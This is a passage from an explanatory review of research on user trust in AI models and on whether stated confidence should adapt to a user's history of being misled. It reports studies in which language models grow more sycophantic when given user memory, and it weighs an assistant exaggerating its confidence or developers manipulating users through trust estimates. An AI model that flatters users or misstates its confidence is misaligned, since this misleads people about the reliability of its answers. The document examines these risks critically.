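Here *a*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the AI's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how much the latest answer counts. With *r* = 0.2 and a score of 0.5, a wrong answer lowers the score to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A right answer after that raises it to 0.36. The formula is another version of the delta rule.

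The researchers compared five methods on 30 sessions that they hadn't used to develop them. They measured how well each method detected high and low trust with an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged moments that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of such moments that the method flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| What the estimate is based on | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
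|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| The running score above | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The running score, weighted by stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| A linear regression of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

No method had an F1 score above 0.5. If precision and recall are both 0.5, half of the users who get a counter-explanation don't have high trust, and half of those with high trust don't get one. Even an F1 of 0.5 may overstate how useful the estimates are, because a method that flagged every moment would score the same if a third of all moments were low-trust.

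A weakness of the running score is that it starts at zero for everyone, so it doesn't account for how much people trusted AI to begin with. It also doesn't include what they did with earlier advice, although an assistant could sometimes observe this. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that a user's past behaviour would help, at least for predicting more of the same behaviour. But the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns the size of a bet and the other a rating of trust.

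In everyday use, the larger obstacle is that all the outcome-based methods depend on *a*<sub>t</sub>, whether the AI was right. An assistant that could identify its wrong answers could correct them. Users often don't know which answers are wrong either, so their trust may change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason note that people may instead rely on their own confidence and a possibly mistaken view of their expertise. A usable estimate of trust would probably have to draw on signs in the conversation, such as whether the user double-checks, argues or asks for sources.

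They also warn that developers could use such an estimate to manipulate people, and recommend telling users when an assistant is tracking their trust. Telling users could itself change how they behave, but the experiments didn't examine this.

### Adapting to a user's decisions instead

An assistant may not need to estimate how much a user trusts it if it can learn which kind of help leads her to good decisions. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a system that learns this. For each new question, Modiste looks up similar questions the user has already answered and calculates how often she was wrong with each kind of help. It then usually chooses the kind with the lowest error rate, but occasionally tries others it has less data on. If she got one of four similar maths questions wrong on her own and three of four wrong after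 seeing a language model's answer, Modiste will tend to hide the model's answer next time.

Modiste worked well when the researchers made sure that different questions called for different help. Thirty people identified animals in 100 images, some of them altered so that either a model's prediction or a consensus of human labels became unreliable. By the last ten images, people using the best version of Modiste made significantly fewer mistakes than people under any fixed policy, though each group had only five people. Another 50 people answered 60 exam questions with or without an early GPT-3.5 model. Modiste did better than giving no help, but no better than always showing the model's answer, since most people benefited from seeing it.

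Modiste needs feedback on whether each decision was right. Srinivasan and Thomason add that it assumes people will keep responding to a given kind of help in the same way, although a bad experience can change their response. The same applies to any policy that learns from past decisions. *AI Recommendations*, an AlphaGalileo press release on research by Buçinca and Gajos at Harvard, describes another system, which used reinforcement learning to decide what support to give. In two experiments, people using the version designed for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people given fixed support that included the answers.

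Feedback is less of a problem for a system that tests users itself. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, gave people deliberately wrong recommendations, called probe questions, to see who would accept them. Participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle, and participants got no feedback during the task. In the first experiment, with 147 participants, answers to two well-chosen probes were enough to classify people as more or less prone to over-reliance with 92% accuracy. The best probes were easy puzzles, where a person who made an effort would notice the mistake.

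That figure may make the result look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers classified people by their behaviour in the first half of the session, which also contained the probes. But an earlier experiment by the same group, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), also found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during a session. Personality questionnaires predicted this rate poorly.

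Over-reliance on the assistant in the puzzle task may have had more to do with effort than with trust. Participants who over-relied more often reported putting in less effort and feeling less pressure, and they tended to score lower on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking. A system that adapts only to reported trust could miss users who don't trust the assistant much but are unwilling to make the effort to check its answers.

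In a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues adapted the help after two probes, which took about six minutes. People prone to over-reliance saw the AI's recommendation only when the AI was certain, while the others also saw it when the AI was uncertain. This made the people prone to over-reliance more accurate than untailored policies did, but made little difference to the others. Exploratory results also suggested that how people learned to use the AI depended on what help they had seen earlier, which supports Srinivasan and Thomason's objection to Modiste.

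Using probes in an everyday assistant would mean deliberately giving people false answers. Users could come to harm by acting on them, and those who discovered the practice would have good reason to trust the assistant less. The policy also depends on an accurate estimate of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Swaroop and colleagues treated their simulated AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, so hiding uncertain recommendations from people prone to over-reliance hid the wrong ones. An assistant that makes confident errors would still show those errors to the people most likely to accept them.

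## Should stated confidence depend on a user's history of being misled?

Srinivasan and Thomason varied the explanations and pauses that users got but did not change the AI's confidence percentage. An assistant that has misled someone could also change the percentage, lowering it out of caution or raising it to offset her doubts. No published trial appears to have varied stated confidence according to a user's record of being misled, so the arguments rest on reasoning and on experiments that each cover part of the question.

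### What a history can show

Suppose a school caretaker has ordered spare parts on an assistant's advice, and two didn't fit. The assistant now estimates an 80% chance that a certain valve will fit her boiler. Whether her history should change that estimate depends on what the assistant can learn from it.

The user's history may show that the assistant is bad at questions about spare parts. That is a reason for it to be less sure with everyone who asks such questions, including people it has never misled. But two errors are weak evidence. If the assistant's 80% confidence rests on the equivalent of 100 checked answers, the Bayesian benchmark lowers it only to 80/102, or about 78%. A developer who found, across thousands of users, that only 60% of such answers were right should lower the figure to 60% for every user.

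Sometimes the errors do depend on her situation or her question. The school may have an old boiler that the assistant knows little about, or she may leave out the model number. The assistant should then be less confident in its answer, but it should give the same confidence figure to anyone else who asks about the same boiler with the same details.

Her history may instead show how she reads the assistant's percentages. After two wrong parts, she might treat 80% as 60%, while a colleague who has had only good luck might treat it as near certainty. Neither habit changes the chance that the valve will fit, but her history does give the assistant a reason to present the answer differently, for example by telling her how to check the valve before she orders it.

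The user may also complain whenever the assistant sounds unsure. That is no reason to change its stated confidence, and raising it to please her would be sycophancy.

The same record can fit several of these readings. If she rejects five recommended parts in a row, she may be discounting the assistant's advice too heavily, or she may know the boiler well and be right, in which case her rejections are evidence that the recommendations were wrong. The assistant usually can't tell which, because nobody finds out whether the rejected parts would have fitted.

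### Working through a discounted 80%

Suppose the assistant is right about 80% of parts and states 80% confidence. The caretaker subtracts 20 points from any confidence it states and orders a part only if the result is at least 70%. That is her break-even point if a part that fits saves her €30 and one that doesn't costs her €70.

At the true 80%, ordering would gain her an average of €10 per part (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70). She takes the figure to mean 60%, so she expects to lose €10 per part and ignores the advice. The table shows the results over 100 parts under four policies.

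| What the assistant states | What she takes it to mean | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Orders nothing | €0 |
| 80% | 60% | Orders nothing | €0 |
| 100% | 80% | Orders all 100 | 80 fit, 20 don't; she gains €1,000 |
| 80%, with a way to check | 60%, then 86% if the part passes | Checks all 100, orders 85 | 80 fit, 5 don't; she gains €1,850 |

Lowering the figure out of caution makes no difference, because she already ignores the higher one. There is a good argument for exaggerating it, since stating 90% would be enough to get her to act, and at first this leaves her €1,000 better off than giving her only the honest figure.

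However, 20 parts that the assistant called certain don't fit, and each is a confident error. If she keeps count, she will find that parts rated "100%" fit only 80% of the time. Her habit of subtracting 20 points is then correct, and she has no reason to drop it. If the errors lead her to subtract more than 30 points, even 100% won't persuade her, and the assistant can't state a higher figure.

With an honest 80%, her discount is a mistake that experience could correct, but she gets no such experience while she orders nothing.

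For the last row, suppose the assistant tells her which number to compare on the old part. The check takes €2 worth of her time, exposes 15 of the 20 wrong parts and never rejects a right one. It seems worthwhile even if she believes the figure is 60%, because she expects to gain 0.6 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 − 2, or €9 per part. If a part passes, her estimate that it is right rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, and she orders it. She also starts to see outcomes that show her discount is too large.

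The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the check being cheap and effective. If each check cost her more than €10.50, she would do better in the short run with the exaggerated figure.

#### Reasons, sources and checks

A reason helps in this way only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. Longer explanations did not meet this condition in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where they made people more confident without helping them spot errors. A source helps only if someone reads it. In an experiment with medical questions reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants said they had used the AI's linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked a link on only 31% to 35%.

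A few precise words can help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed people recorded exchanges in which a human told an AI which puzzle piece to place but couldn't see the AI's board. Participants took the human's role and said whether they would accept each move. Those who saw only the AI's original messages, which were often vague, accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones. Another group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, which added about five words to each message. They accepted 79% of right moves but only 57% of wrong ones.

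The description let people compare what the AI had done with what the human had asked for, and it included nothing about confidence. Users can't make that comparison for many of the questions they ask a chat assistant, and these participants were judging recordings, with about 40 people in each group. Still, their acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points while their acceptance of right ones did not fall, which is the change a user who has been misled needs.

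### The case for adjusting the percentage

Exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's decisions in experiments reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou modelled how people combine an AI's advice with their own judgement, then used that model to alter the AI's stated confidence to improve people's final decisions, even though the altered figures were no longer calibrated. This probably worked because, as in the caretaker's case, people who give good advice too little weight do better when the AI overstates its confidence.

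The experiments did not test whether this benefit lasts over months of use, as people discover that the figures are too high. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 answers when they saw every outcome. An assistant could respond by exaggerating more, but its stated confidence would soon reach 100%. Everyday users see fewer outcomes, so the exaggeration might work for longer, but only because they take longer to discover it. Vodrahalli and colleagues also adjusted for how people in general use advice rather than for one person's bad experiences.

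In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez make a different argument for taking the user into account. They show that calibrated confidence can mislead a sensible person if it is set without regard to what she already believes. In the invented example below, the four cells contain equal numbers of answers.

| | Assistant states 60% | Assistant states 80% |
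|---|---|---|
| **User thinks the answer is right** | 90% are right | 70% are right |
| **User doubts the answer** | 30% are right | 90% are right |

The assistant is calibrated overall, because the columns average 60% and 80%. But when the user thinks an answer is right, she should trust it more if the assistant states the lower figure. Few people would discover such a rule. Many of Li and Steyvers's participants never learned that higher percentages meant worse answers, even though they received immediate feedback.

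Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a stricter form of calibration avoids the problem. If the stated figures are also accurate within each level of the user's own confidence, one of her best policies is always to trust an answer more when the assistant is more confident. In the example, the assistant would state 90%, 70%, 30% and 90% in the four cells. Data from four decision tasks suggested that confidence calibrated this way may lead to better decisions.

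Their argument supports using the caretaker's opinion of this valve, because it helps predict whether the valve will fit. It doesn't support using her disappointment over earlier parts. A chat assistant would also have to learn her opinion without adopting it.

A direct trial could begin like the betting game, by exposing everyone to several confident errors. Researchers would then randomly assign people to get honest percentages, honest percentages with a way to check them, or percentages raised to offset each person's measured discount. They would need to follow people for weeks and reveal only some of the outcomes, because an exaggeration that helps at first could do harm once people notice it.

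### Whether hedging makes users more discriminating

An assistant can also change how confident it sounds, for example by hedging more when a user believes it too readily. This improves her judgement if she accepts fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones, but not if she just becomes warier of both to the same degree.

#### Hedges in words

Kim and colleagues' experiment gives the most encouraging result. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from an AI that was right on four of the questions. The first of these three saw the answers without hedges. In the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers to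 hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Participants without the AI did at least as well as those with it (74.2%), which isn't surprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. The percentages below include every case where the participant's answer matched the AI's, so they aren't comparable with over-reliance rates based on disagreements.

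| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |

Participants did get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, although the hedges did not indicate which were wrong, perhaps because the hedges prompted them to look for better evidence. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were also less keen to use the system than the group without hedges (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). A developer who judged the hedges by that rating alone might remove them.

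In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people couldn't look anything up. Two further groups saw precise descriptions with hedges added. For one group, the researchers used their knowledge of the right moves to put hedges on about half of the wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 36%, while acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%.

The other group saw the hedge whenever the AI's reported uncertainty passed a threshold. On the moves in this study, that uncertainty was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones. Participants accepted 50% of wrong moves and 60% of right ones. This 10-point gap was about half the gap with the description alone, so these hedges made people more wary and worse at telling right moves from wrong ones.

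A real assistant is in the position of this last group, because it has to decide when to hedge without knowing the answer. Better estimates of uncertainty would help. (Poelitz and colleagues summarise the medical experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report a significant gain for first-person hedges.)

#### Scores for whole answers, steps and words

Perhaps users need to see which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people using similar medical questions, and half of the AI's answers were again wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty scores, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or a score for each word.

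None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without scores and between 62% and 65% with them. People in every group accepted more right answers than wrong ones, and the scores did not significantly change that difference. Word-level scores, however, raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and step-level scores made people less likely to click links (32% against 56%) or search the web (25% against 34%).

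Step-level scores didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which counts against Villavicencio and colleagues' suggestion that the scores may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. The model produced the scores itself, and such estimates are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. People may therefore have relied on detailed but unreliable scores instead of doing the kind of searches that made hedges useful in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

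#### Labels and warnings

The largest test of confidence labels found small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Among those who saw an indication of confidence, high confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to correctness, so people could not have used the labels to find errors.

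Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.4 points on average after a wrong answer and rose by about half a point after a right one. The type of label no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust fell more after high-confidence errors than after low-confidence ones. This supports the worry about telling the caretaker "100%", although participants saw only one answer and had not used the chatbot before.

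In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some read it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. An assistant needs to explain "85%" to someone who reads it that way before considering whether to adjust the figure.

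General warnings seem to make people trust AI assistants less without making them more confident in deciding when to use one. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants cards describing the risks of using language models for health questions, with examples, while the others saw only the usual one-line disclaimer. The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Confidence in deciding when to use an assistant was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

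Participants did not judge whether answers were right or wrong, so the study can't show whether they became better at telling the difference. They did distinguish between tasks. After the cards, their preference for assistants over ordinary search fell for medical questions and for help with impairments, but not for emotional companionship.

None of these studies selected people by whether an AI had misled them. For the caretaker, who already takes 80% to mean 60%, more hedging would probably make matters worse unless it prompted her to check. Her colleague who treats 80% as certainty might benefit from more hedging, but a hedge works best when it is tied to a real sign of error or gives him something to look up.

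### Risks of adapting to a record of the user

To adjust confidence for each user, an assistant needs to keep some record of her. That record may change more than the assistant's percentages.

#### Memory and sycophancy

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Sometimes a model also received a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them. The table shows how often a reply failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and the estimated change in percentage points.

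| Model | No context | With two weeks of conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Memory profiles had the largest effects, but they came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Even unrelated conversations that mentioned no student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five models date from 2025, and the results for GPT 5.1 show that the problem isn't inevitable.

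The study measured approval of users' behaviour, not stated confidence, but it suggests how a well-meant note about a user could backfire. A developer might store the note "this user has had two bad answers and dislikes vague replies" so that the assistant will offer the user more ways to check its answers. A sycophantic model could instead respond by sounding more certain.

Training on descriptions of users can also change how a model interprets their intentions. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents that differed mainly in the motives they attributed to chatbot users. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users inferred bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. However, it scored lowest of all the versions on three measures of sycophancy. These documents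 described users in general and changed the model through training, so a stored note about one distrustful person could have quite a different effect.

#### Different odds for different users

Suppose the caretaker and her colleague ask about the same valve and give the same details. The assistant states 100% confidence to her because she doubts its answers, and 60% to him because he believes them too readily. If they compare answers, they will learn that the percentage depends on who is asking as well as on the valve, and neither will be able to use it to judge the next answer.

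A careless audit could also miss the errors such a policy causes. Suppose an assistant states 100% confidence to 100 doubtful users and 60% to 100 trusting users, and its answers are right 80% of the time in both groups. Average confidence and average accuracy are then both 80%. The developer has to check the two confidence levels separately to see that each is off by 20 points.

#### Manipulation

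An assistant that can estimate how much someone discounts its claims can also estimate how much it must exaggerate to make her act. In the caretaker's case, the exaggeration at least serves her interests at first. But a company that earned a commission on every valve could use the same estimate to sell her parts that were unlikely to fit.

Evidence that tailoring makes an assistant more persuasive is mixed. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people considered a budget for a fictional flood barrier, and an assistant then argued against the experts who had recommended it. The assistant explained its points to some participants in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and it was warm and complimentary to some.

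The neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and tailoring made no detectable difference to that decision. The researchers designed the scenario so that neither side was right, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake.

This counts against the idea that mentioning a person's hobbies makes an assistant much more persuasive, but the researchers did not tailor anything to how much people trusted the assistant. People who trusted it more were more easily persuaded, which gives a manipulative developer a reason to identify them.

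### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for how their models should express confidence. In its Model Spec (December 2025 version), OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. It ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under its rules on sycophancy, the assistant may acknowledge a user's view but may not change its position just to agree.

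In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not to flatter them.

Anthropic's standard most clearly rules out claiming 100% confidence to overcome the caretaker's doubts, or 60% to restrain her colleague. Both companies' rules allow the assistant to give the caretaker a part number to compare. They also let it choose between honest wordings, which can affect whether users agree with it. "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but" express much the same doubt, yet in Kim and colleagues' study only the first significantly changed how often participants agreed with the AI.
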